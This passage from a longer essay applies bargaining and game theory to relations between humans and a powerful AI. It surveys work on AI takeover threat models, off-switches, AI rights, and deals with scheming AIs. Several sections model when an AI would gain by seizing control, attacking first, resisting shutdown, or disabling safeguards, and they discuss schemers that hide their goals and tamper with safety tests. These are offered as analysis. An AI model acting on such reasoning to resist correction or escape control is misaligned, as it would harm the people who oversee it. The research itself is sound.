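In the example, if the two sides start with even odds, a jump in one side's chance of winning to anything above 0.56 is enough to cause war. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in several kinds of commitment problem.

Slower growth in the AI's strength can prevent the war, but humans still end up with very little. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. By the same formula, the AI can always offer humans enough to keep them from attacking. It can give them 91 per cent of the income in the first round and 5 percentage points less in each round after that, down to 51 per cent in the ninth. In the tenth round, the AI reaches its full strength and leaves them 1 per cent.

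Goldstein therefore proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out AIs that recursively improve themselves. To protect the humans' share as well as the peace, a cap would have to hold, not just slow the growth. The AI might welcome a cap because, as Fearon notes, a rising side may want to limit its own strength to avoid being attacked.

### Deals that change the balance of power

An agreement can itself make one side stronger. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies disputes of this kind. In one of his earlier examples, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and war followed.

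Humans and AIs may have to bargain over whether an AI can improve itself and whether humans can switch it off. Goldstein thinks compromise would be unusually hard, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power to the AI, and an off-switch shifts it to humans.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a conflict over an off-switch without any bargaining. The AI can submit to humans, who may shut it down, or seize control, which always succeeds but brings a one-time loss. Suppose the AI values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the one before, and humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each period. Submission is then worth about 50 periods' reward, and control is worth 99 periods' reward minus the loss. The AI gains by seizing control if the loss is less than about 49 periods' reward.

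The paper concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans will foresee the takeover and try to shut it down first. But this holds only if neither side can offer the other anything. If humans could bind themselves to reduce the chance of a shutdown to 0.1 per cent, submission would be worth 91 periods' reward to the AI, and a takeover that lost it 10 periods' reward would no longer be worthwhile. The harder problem is whether the AI could trust humans to keep such a promise, and whether humans could safely make it.

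### Attacking before there is an offer

Under the principle, the threatened side also gets a last chance to improve its offer, but a surprise attack removes this chance. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

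Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.95 if both sides were ready, 0.99 if it struck first and 0.80 if humans struck first. With the same costs as before, the AI needs at least 0.96 of the prize for peace to be as good as a surprise attack, and humans need at least 0.16. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division gives both sides enough. This problem arises whenever the gap between the AI's probability of winning if it strikes first and if humans do, here 0.19, is larger than the total cost of the war, here 0.07.

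Fearon doubts that this starts many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they didn't reason this way. He thinks such advantages mostly make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. This may not be very reassuring in a conflict with an AI, where one successful cyberattack might disable the other side's means of response. Totschnig argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025) that earlier thinkers have neglected the possibility that an AI might see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them.

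### Wars without agreed limits

A war can stay limited if both sides respect some obvious line, such as a coast, a border or the ban on nuclear weapons. Such a line is what Schelling called a focal point, a solution that people expect one another to choose. Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would share few focal points, so a war between them would escalate. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, in which case humans would have nothing similar to spare in return for AIs sparing human cities.

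In his example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will do the same.

The outside option then no longer has the fixed value that the principle assumes. This doesn't affect the deal in the example, because both 0.1 and 0.4 are less than half. But suppose a limited war would be worth 0.92 to a dominant AI and a total war 0.60. Humans could claim 0.08 if both sides expected a limited war, and 0.40 if both expected a total one.

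Limits on war can therefore reduce what the weaker side can claim, depending on whom they protect. A rule that spares human cities lowers k, which doesn't affect the humans' share under the principle. A rule that spares data centres lowers c, which makes war less damaging for the AI and leaves humans with a smaller share. Humans might still accept such a rule if it was the only way to protect their cities, since they can't be sure of a deal.

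Goldstein suggests several ways to create focal points:

- AI developers could clearly separate civilian from military AIs.
- Humans could publish a "price list" that matches each of their cities with a computing cluster, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard.
- Humans could give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

A territory would give AIs something to lose in a war, but it might also give them an income during a deadlock, which would strengthen their position in the talks.

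His other proposals would change the odds or the value of peace. AIs with very different designs, or with loyalties to different countries, might find it harder to join forces against humans. That would lower p or raise c, which would make war less attractive and increase what humans can claim. He also hopes that democratic institutions for AIs would help, because democracies almost never fight one another. And he hopes that more trade, supported by legal rights for AIs, would give both sides more to lose from war.

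## When the alternative is to leave or do without each other

In the main war example, fighting was worth 0.92 of the prize to the AI, so humans could claim 0.08. But if the AI could get 0.97 by carrying on without humans and leaving them alone, humans could claim only 0.03. Once separation is worth more to the AI than war, making war worse for the AI no longer improves the humans' deal.

### Three meanings of exit

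Humans could walk away from a dominant AI in at least three ways:

- Living apart: humans stop dealing with the AI for good and support themselves. They get what they can produce alone, and the AI loses whatever they added to its output.
- Moving to a rival: humans take their work, and any property they can move, to another AI. They get whatever terms they can bargain for there. The AI they leave loses their contribution and may face a stronger competitor.
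- Withholding work: humans stay where they are but stop producing for the AI. They live on savings or on what they make for themselves, and the AI loses their output until the strike ends.

Living apart or moving to a rival ends the talks, so each is an outside option. Talks usually continue during a strike, so what each side receives while it lasts is an impasse payoff.

### What humans add

Suppose humans and an AI can produce 100 together, while the AI could produce 97 alone and humans could produce 1. Both sides are equally patient, offers are quick, and neither side receives anything during the talks. The AI's outside option is worth more than half of the 100, so it binds. The AI gets 97 and humans get 3, which is all they add to what the AI could produce alone.

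The table shows the humans' share for different values of what they could produce alone.

| Humans alone | Outside option principle | Split-the-difference | Final offer by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | no deal | no deal | no deal |

Under the outside option principle, humans gain nothing by raising their outside option from 1 to 2. If they could produce 4 alone, they would make no deal and would have 4 instead of 3.

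An AI that can do without humans would probably keep producing while it bargained with them. If both sides produce as much during the talks as they would alone, the 97 and the 1 are impasse payoffs. The two sides then split only the remaining 2, as in the split-the-difference column, and humans do gain from becoming more self-sufficient.

A second AI to which the humans' work is also worth 3 can protect them from a bad final offer, because it might outbid an offer of 1. But it can't make the first AI pay more than 3, since the first AI would rather carry on alone.

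### Four reasons not to take everything

The example assumes that the AI keeps to a deal and leaves humans alone if they don't reach one. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if the AI could take what it wanted. His AI is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson works through four games in which humans have different ways to restrain the AI.

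In the opening game, governments can still punish the AI. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and humans then decide whether to respond. Their threat to punish theft is credible only if punishing it costs them less than tolerating it. If a theft costs them 10 and punishing it costs 6, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishing it costs 15, the AI steals the zinc and humans do nothing.

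Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby, to which humans can move some of their zinc production. The AI can now steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that humans stay. The game repeats forever, and if the AI ever steals everything, humans leave and never come back. Let

- S be what the AI gets in one round by stealing everything,
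- T be what it gets in each round by skimming,
- s be what it gets in each round after humans have fled, and
- δ be its discount factor.

Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing brings S now and s in every later round, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the AI prefers to skim if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the AI's immediate gain from stealing, and the left-hand side is the discounted fall in what it can take once humans have gone.

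Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then skims if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and stealing 190. At δ = 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing 110, so the AI takes everything and humans flee.

In the third game, humans have nowhere to go, perhaps because the AIs have agreed not to compete. The AI can still gain by taxing them instead of robbing them. People who lose everything have little reason to produce a surplus again, so s now stands for the little the AI could take from them afterwards. The condition is the same as before. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output. The AI might also gain by publicly limiting its share, since people who expect to keep more may produce more.

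This would not necessarily be a good life. Thompson notes that the same logic applies to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education only as far as this raised the value of what it could extract from them.

In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, for example because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. If humans produce a large surplus, the AI will steal it. So they produce only what they need for themselves, and the AI has to choose between paying in advance for more and ignoring them. Suppose the zinc is worth 60 to the AI after the cost of buying it, and the AI could gain 50 by ignoring humans and doing something else. If it discounts the zinc by 10 per cent for the wait, trade is worth 54 and it pays. If it discounts the zinc by 20 per cent, trade is worth only 48, so it ignores humans and they are left at subsistence.

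Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. He describes humans as worse off with each successive game. But in the model, people whom the AI pays in advance get the full benefit of trade, which is better than being taxed. They are worse off if the AI ignores them.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He therefore warns against trying to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

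### Leaving as a punishment

Under the outside option principle, a binding outside option works because the other side has to match it in an offer. Exit works differently in Thompson's second game, where nobody makes offers. The AI decides how much to take, and it holds back because it would lose future income if humans left.

In Thompson's game, the patient AI therefore takes less than the impatient one, 40 rather than 100. In ordinary haggling, by contrast, a more patient AI gets a larger share unless an outside option binds.

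A poor alternative can also be useful in a way that the principle rules out. Thompson assumes that humans lose less when their own AI skims from them than they would by moving to the rival. Under the principle, the AI could ignore the option of moving. In Thompson's argument, moving only has to be better than staying and being robbed in every round.

But the threat to leave forever may not be credible. Suppose the AI steals everything once and then offers to go back to skimming. Humans would do better to accept than to flee, because Thompson ranks skimming at home above life under the rival. If the AI expects them to accept, it has much less to fear from stealing. Thompson shows that fleeing is better than being robbed forever, but not that it is better than accepting the offer. The threat is credible if humans believe that an AI that has stolen once will keep stealing.

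The patience condition also doesn't determine how much humans keep. With δ = 0.9, the AI in the example would rather skim than steal even if skimming brought it only 19 a round. But it has no reason to stop at 19 if it can take 40 or 60 without driving people away. How much it can take depends on how much the rival would take and what it would cost people to switch.

### Can humans leave, and would the AI miss them?

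Thompson suggests that a rival AI might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. It might also be just as greedy and less patient, in which case it would rob the refugees. If the AIs agreed to turn refugees away, humans would be back in the game with no exit.

Leaving could also be hard. In Thompson's model, the AI can't stop people from moving after it has robbed them. But an AI that no government can punish may well be able to close a border or cut off a network. Some people could perhaps work for a rival over the internet, but they couldn't take fixed assets such as a zinc mine with them.

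Thompson expects a powerful AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could do with stolen resources. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a future in which physical labour, mostly from robots, could double in days or weeks. If the AI could double whatever it stole by the next round, and human output didn't grow as fast, 100 next round would be worth only 50 to it now. Its discount factor would then be 0.5, at which it takes everything. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would also have reason to hurry.

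Payment in advance works only if the AI can't take the payment back. If it is strong enough to seize all the zinc, it could probably also seize whatever it paid, unless people had already used it up. It might also threaten to hurt people who don't produce enough, which Thompson's game doesn't allow. People can withhold work only from an AI that can't force them to do it.

Above all, humans must have something to withhold. Forethought expects rapid industrial growth to begin with human workers following directions from AI, before robots replace them. A strike would hurt the AI most at this stage. If the AI could produce only 40 of the 100 alone, humans would get 50 under the principle. They would get 40 once it could produce 60 alone, and 3 once it could produce 97. An AI that loses little by waiting for its robots will hold out for the later terms, just as it would if its military strength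 were growing.

The early stage may be short. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she calls this a fairly late milestone. She suggests also forecasting how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow the AIs' directions.

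So far, we have treated humans as if they bargained as one person. Suppose the AI needs a million people to run its mines and power stations, and almost anybody could do the work under its direction. It would lose a lot if all of humanity went on strike, but almost nothing if a single miner did, because billions of others could take the job. If people bargain separately, the AI may be able to pay them far less than the value they add as a group.

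### The dispute over comparative advantage

Thompson answers the worry that a superintelligent AI would have no use for human work. He argues that even if it could produce zinc better than humans can, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. His argument applies comparative advantage, a theory David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

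MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the theory with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make them, and Sylvania needs 50. Sylvania is slower at making both, but its disadvantage is smaller for hot dogs. If Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

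Trade saves each country hours compared with what it could do if the other left it alone. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains, the theory therefore assumes that both sides own themselves and can refuse to trade. If Freedonia conquered Sylvania, Freedonia's ruler might still make the Sylvanians produce hot dogs, because that would be efficient, but he would not have to give them any buns in return. The Sylvanians' outside option might then be death instead of the self-sufficiency that Ricardo's model assumes.

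The same assumption affects the worked example. Suppose 7 of the 97 that the AI could produce alone come from land and energy that now belong to humans. If humans could keep these resources when the two sides part, the AI would have only 90 alone, and humans could claim 10 rather than the 3 they can claim if the AI takes them. How much humans can claim by separating therefore depends on what they could defend by force, or on rules that the AI respects.

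Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not leave humans their share of the sunlight just because that share was small. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.000000045 per cent of its energy income by leaving a gap for Earth. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he has no reason to hand over. Humans could not easily deter the AI from taking the sunlight either. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, Earth's sunlight is worth as much to the AI as 20 years' supply received at once. Humans would have to make the AI lose more energy than that if it took the sunlight, and that is far more energy than humans have ever used.

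The defenders' best reply is that the AI would have to give up more valuable work to do without human workers. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith, gives the example of a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor would produce $200. It is therefore better to use the AI as an engineer and let the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

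This fits the outside option principle. The total is $2,200 an hour with the human doctor and $2,000 without her. If she had to bargain with the owner of the AI, she could claim the $200 that she adds. The AI would produce $1,000 in her job, but that doesn't matter as long as it has more valuable work to do.

But the doctor also needs food, land and energy. Suppose these could instead support computing worth $150 for every hour she works. Employing her still produces a gain of $50. If the computing were worth $300, the AI's owner would do better to let her go and use the resources for computing. Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses, whose work isn't always worth the hay they eat. According to a commenter on the essay about horses, the United States had about 20 million of them in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

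Smith accepts much of this. His argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply equally to humans, such as a shortage of chips. If the limit is energy or land, AI could bid up the price until people couldn't afford to live. He thinks bottlenecks in chip-making may prevent this, but he also suggests laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. His argument assumes that humans own the AI, so it is more useful for predicting wages in an economy that humans still control than for predicting what a dominant AI would let them keep.

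Another difficulty is that much less capable helpers can create more work than they save. A commenter on the essay about horses imagines a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Most people would refuse even if the toddler worked for free, because they would have to supervise and the food would probably be wasted. Similarly, if an AI has to spend more computing power checking human work than it saves by using it, the AI is better off without that work.

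### How much human work could be worth

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. People can still earn a wage, because their work saves computing power that has other uses. If replacing an hour of somebody's work would take $30 of computing, that person can't earn more than $30 an hour.

Smith and Restrepo disagree about what happens as the economy grows. Smith expects the value of AI's best uses to keep rising with society's wealth, so that people might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, wages stop rising with output, and workers' share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to about 10^18 operations a second and that the economy might eventually perform 10^54. Eight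 billion brains would account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that.

People with a tiny share of the total need not be poor. If humans add 3 to a total of 100 today and 3 to a total of a million later, they can live equally well in both cases. Their bargaining position is also the same, because they can still claim the 3 they add. But a strike would be much less noticeable in the second case. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while in the economy he describes "we would not be missed".

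Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, provided they could live apart. Suppose the average wage was 50 before AI. A small but representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and still make 50 each. If they were adding only 40 each to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that competition has already used up every such gain, so the average wage must be at least 50. Some individuals could still earn less than they used to.

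Restrepo notes that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, people's combined income from wages and land would still rise, because they own the land. A dominant AI that seized the land would also take that income, and people would have nowhere to set up the zone.

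## Arrangements that raise what the weaker party can get

A weaker party with nowhere to go may still be able to change the conditions it bargains under. The table lists four such changes.

| Change | Term in the model | When it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make the stronger side's alternative worse | Its outside option | The option doesn't bind, or the stronger side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer |
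| Make delay costlier for the stronger side, or easier for the weaker one | Discount rates and impasse payoffs | The stronger side's outside option binds both before and after the change |
| Secure the right to answer every offer | The moment at which a party can leave | The two outside options together are worth the whole surplus |
| Have a third party enforce the deal | Which deals both sides can rely on | Both would keep the deal anyway, or one of them can defy the enforcer |

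### What each change is worth

An off-switch for AIs can be useful even if it is unreliable, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In the main war example, the AI would win with probability 0.95 and suffer damage worth 0.03 of the prize, so war would be worth 0.92 to it and humans could claim 0.08. Suppose an off-switch worked one time in five, and humans won whenever it worked. The AI's chance of winning would fall to 0.76, war would be worth 0.73 to it, and humans could claim 0.27.

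They also suggest a "dead hand", a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Most ordinary computing runs on other hardware, so this might hurt an AI much more than people. If a victorious AI lost 0.4 of the prize this way, war would be worth 0.54 to the AI and humans could claim 0.46. If it lost 0.5, the two sides would share equally, and a more destructive system would not increase the humans' share. However, the AI would have good reason to disable the system before attacking, and a false alarm would cause the damage needlessly.

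Patience wouldn't help humans in this example, because the AI's option of war binds. Changing how much each side loses from delay helps more when the stronger side's advantage is what it receives during the talks. When an endless deadlock was worth 70 to Karl and 10 to Ruth, she got 20. If a court froze the property until they agreed, neither would receive anything in the meantime, and she would get 50. If Karl could also leave the talks and get 60 elsewhere, she would get 40.

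In the war example, the right to answer every offer is worth 0.07 to humans. This equals the two sides' combined loss from fighting, so the right becomes less valuable as that loss shrinks.

Enforcement matters most when one side is growing stronger. In the earlier example where the AI's strength was about to jump, an enforcer that could guarantee humans 0.4 of the later income would prevent the war. But the enforcer would have to be strong enough to compel the AI, and humans would then depend on what the enforcer wanted.

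### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein make the fullest proposal for changing these conditions by law. They consider an AI of "moderate power", one that humans can't reliably control but that can't be sure of beating them. Its goals conflict with human goals, and each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans could be shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals.

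| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI ignores humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium.

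The figures are invented, but Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates incentives like these. An AI is its owner's property, and a company has good reason to shut down or retrain one that pursues the wrong goals. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would side with the company. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting wouldn't deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

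An attack can come without warning, as with Fearon's two gunslingers, so dividing the gains from peace differently wouldn't help. Each side would need at least 5,000 to do as well from peace as from an unanswered attack, but peace yields only 6,000 in total.

### Why a right not to be shut down isn't enough

Suppose a law forbade people to shut down or reprogram an AI needlessly, but still let its owner make it work nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans can now exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI can obey or attack. If humans exploit it and it obeys, they get 3,500 instead of the 5,000 they would get without the law, and the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing. The AI obeys because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and humans exploit it because ignoring it would bring them only 3,000.

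Humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI, because it could get 5,000 by attacking them if they left it alone.

The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a side gets U from an unanswered attack and the law transfers t to the AI. The AI obeys only if t is more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if U − t is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if U is more than 4,000. If U is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can keep the peace.

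The AI would also have little reason to trust that the law will last. Everything the law gives the AI comes out of the humans' share, so humans would always gain by repealing it later, and they would have even more reason to do so if they expected the AI to grow stronger. An AI that foresees this will attack now, and humans who expect that attack will attack now too.

### Why trade might keep the peace

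Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Corporations already have these rights, and they aren't conscious either. A contract not to fight would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary exchanges, such as trading a vaccine formula for computing time. Property rights let an AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue stops people from extorting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

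In the example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A side that breaks a contract gets only 2, because of damages and legal costs. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than an unanswered attack would have brought.

That number leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, and if δ is any lower, no number of trades is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the parties trade. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one trade a week is worth about 3,100 in total and one trade a day about 21,900.

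The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. A real AI might well keep its past earnings. It would then compare an attack only with the trades still to come, so a long history of peaceful trade would not guarantee future peace.

The outside option principle can also be used to estimate who gets the gains from trade. Trade protects humans to the extent that an attack would destroy what they add. Suppose trade raises the prize in the war example from 100 to 110, and war would permanently end trade. War is still worth 92 to the AI, so humans get 18 instead of 8. If the AI could produce the extra 10 without humans, the winner of a war would take all 110, so war would be worth 101.5 to the AI and humans would get only 8.5.

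Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. Like Noah Smith, they expect human work to keep its value if AIs are short of chips, but not if AIs are short of energy. They also say that if the first AI considered for rights can already defeat humans while losing almost nothing, granting it rights makes no difference, because humans die either way.

Even very valuable trade doesn't make peace certain, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should cooperate only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will. If trade is worth 5,100, each side has to be 91 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still force AIs to work. People would be sacrificing that advantage, so granting the rights then would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a statement.

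An AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would ban both, at least without human oversight, and require AIs to keep records for regulators. They wouldn't give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An AI that owns property can also be fined, which gives the law a means of controlling it that doesn't exist today. But property could also strengthen the AI's position in a deadlock, as having its own territory might.

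### Offering deals to today's AIs

AIs are currently the weaker party. In June 2026, Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* described a small group of researchers who want to offer AIs money, computing time or something else the AIs might value. In return, an AI might admit that it has tampered with a safety test, or report other AIs that misbehave.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) sets out the idea in most detail. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals and works against its developers when it can. The proposal concerns schemers whose chance of gaining significant control over the future is 1 per cent or less. Such an AI can expect a stronger model to replace it soon, probably one with different goals, so its outside option is poor. The developer would pay into a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests.

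By the outside option principle, the AI's poor alternative wouldn't in itself reduce its share. The developer's alternatives are the bigger problem. If the AI's help is worth 100 and the developer could get 80 by monitoring it more closely or using another model, the AI can claim at most 20. It may get much less, because the developer decides when the conversation ends and can make final offers. Redwood Research adds that the AI will by default forget the negotiation, while the developer keeps whatever it has learned, so Redwood recommends promising compensation to an AI that reveals its misalignment.

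The AI also has good reason to doubt that it will be paid. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains that people routinely lie to AIs in tests and that developers control much of what AIs see and believe. The more the AI doubts it will be paid, the more the developer has to promise. Suppose an AI would help for a guaranteed payment of 4. If it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of being paid, the developer has to promise it 40. At 3 per cent, the developer would have to promise about 133, which is more than the help is worth. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, distrust can use up the whole gain from a deal in this way.

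Lukas Finnveden argued for credible promises to AIs in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. He and two colleagues have proposed that developers attach a special tag to genuine offers, never use it when lying, and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests.

There is little evidence so far that payment works. Transformer describes an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to them. In one version, they offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and they paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections directly to Fish did.

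A badly designed offer could backfire. If a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI may conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

### Would an AI keep its side?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that an AI would keep a promise only while doing so served its goals. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss a deal in which people let a young AI become superintelligent in return for a promise of a large part of the universe's resources. They argue that human honour is a quirk of evolution that AIs are unlikely to share. Once the AI was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Humans would get whatever they could claim at that point, which might be nothing.

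Yudkowsky and Soares add that the deal would fail even if the AI could bind itself, because people couldn't tell whether it had. They compare this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if they are more than 80 per cent sure it works, and a dealer who notices the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people would have to trust the tools.

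Two AIs might reach a better arrangement if they could read each other's code. Researchers at MIRI designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is quite different. People can't take part in such an arrangement because they would have to work out, before a superintelligence existed, how it would decide.

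Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals. They doubt that a later, smarter version would feel bound by those deals, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. They also insist that people should keep their own promises to AIs.

Redwood Research replies that developers can buy things they can check, such as a demonstration of how the AI hides its reasoning. For the rest, they could hold the payment in escrow until better tools show whether the AI ever sabotaged its work. The AI would then have a stake in a future that humans control. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 100 to the AI, and attempting one would forfeit a payment of 10. If the AI fully trusts the developer to pay, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If it sees only an even chance of being paid, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A small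 payment in escrow can therefore restrain a weak AI but not a strong one.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't need an honourable AI either, since the AI keeps each contract to avoid paying damages and to preserve future trades. In effect, both replies accept that an AI will keep its word only while it benefits from doing so. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about which deals are worth discussing. The objection seems decisive against letting an AI become unstoppable in return for a share later, but it has much less force against paying a weak AI for evidence it hands over today.

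### Arrangements that don't rely on promises

The most direct arrangement that needs very little trust is an immediate exchange of things that both sides can check and neither can take back. A developer could give an AI computing time to use immediately on tasks it prefers, in return for a report of a security flaw that engineers can confirm. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals of this kind over attempts to make long-term promises more believable.

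The parties can split a larger exchange into instalments. If a helper delivers 100 units of help in 50 steps and the payer pays after each step, neither can gain more than about 2 units' worth by cheating. But if both know which step is the last, the payer has no reason to pay for it. The helper can foresee this and stop one step earlier, which creates the same problem at the step before. Instalments work better when neither side knows how long the exchange will last.

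An off-switch or an automatic dead hand requires no promise from the AI, because it changes what the AI would get by fighting. But it must keep working as the AI grows more capable. Asking the AI to help build it is risky. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI clever enough to design robust safeguards could also make them easy to bypass.

An arrangement with a third party still requires trust. With Redwood Research's foundation, the AI has to rely more on the trustees than on the developer, which may well be easier. Humans facing a dominant AI would need an enforcer that could defeat it, probably another AI.

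If the right to answer an offer depends only on the AI's promise to hear a reply before it attacks, the AI can break that promise when it matters. The right is more secure if the AI physically can't attack before a reply arrives, for instance because people in several places have to unlock the equipment it would need.
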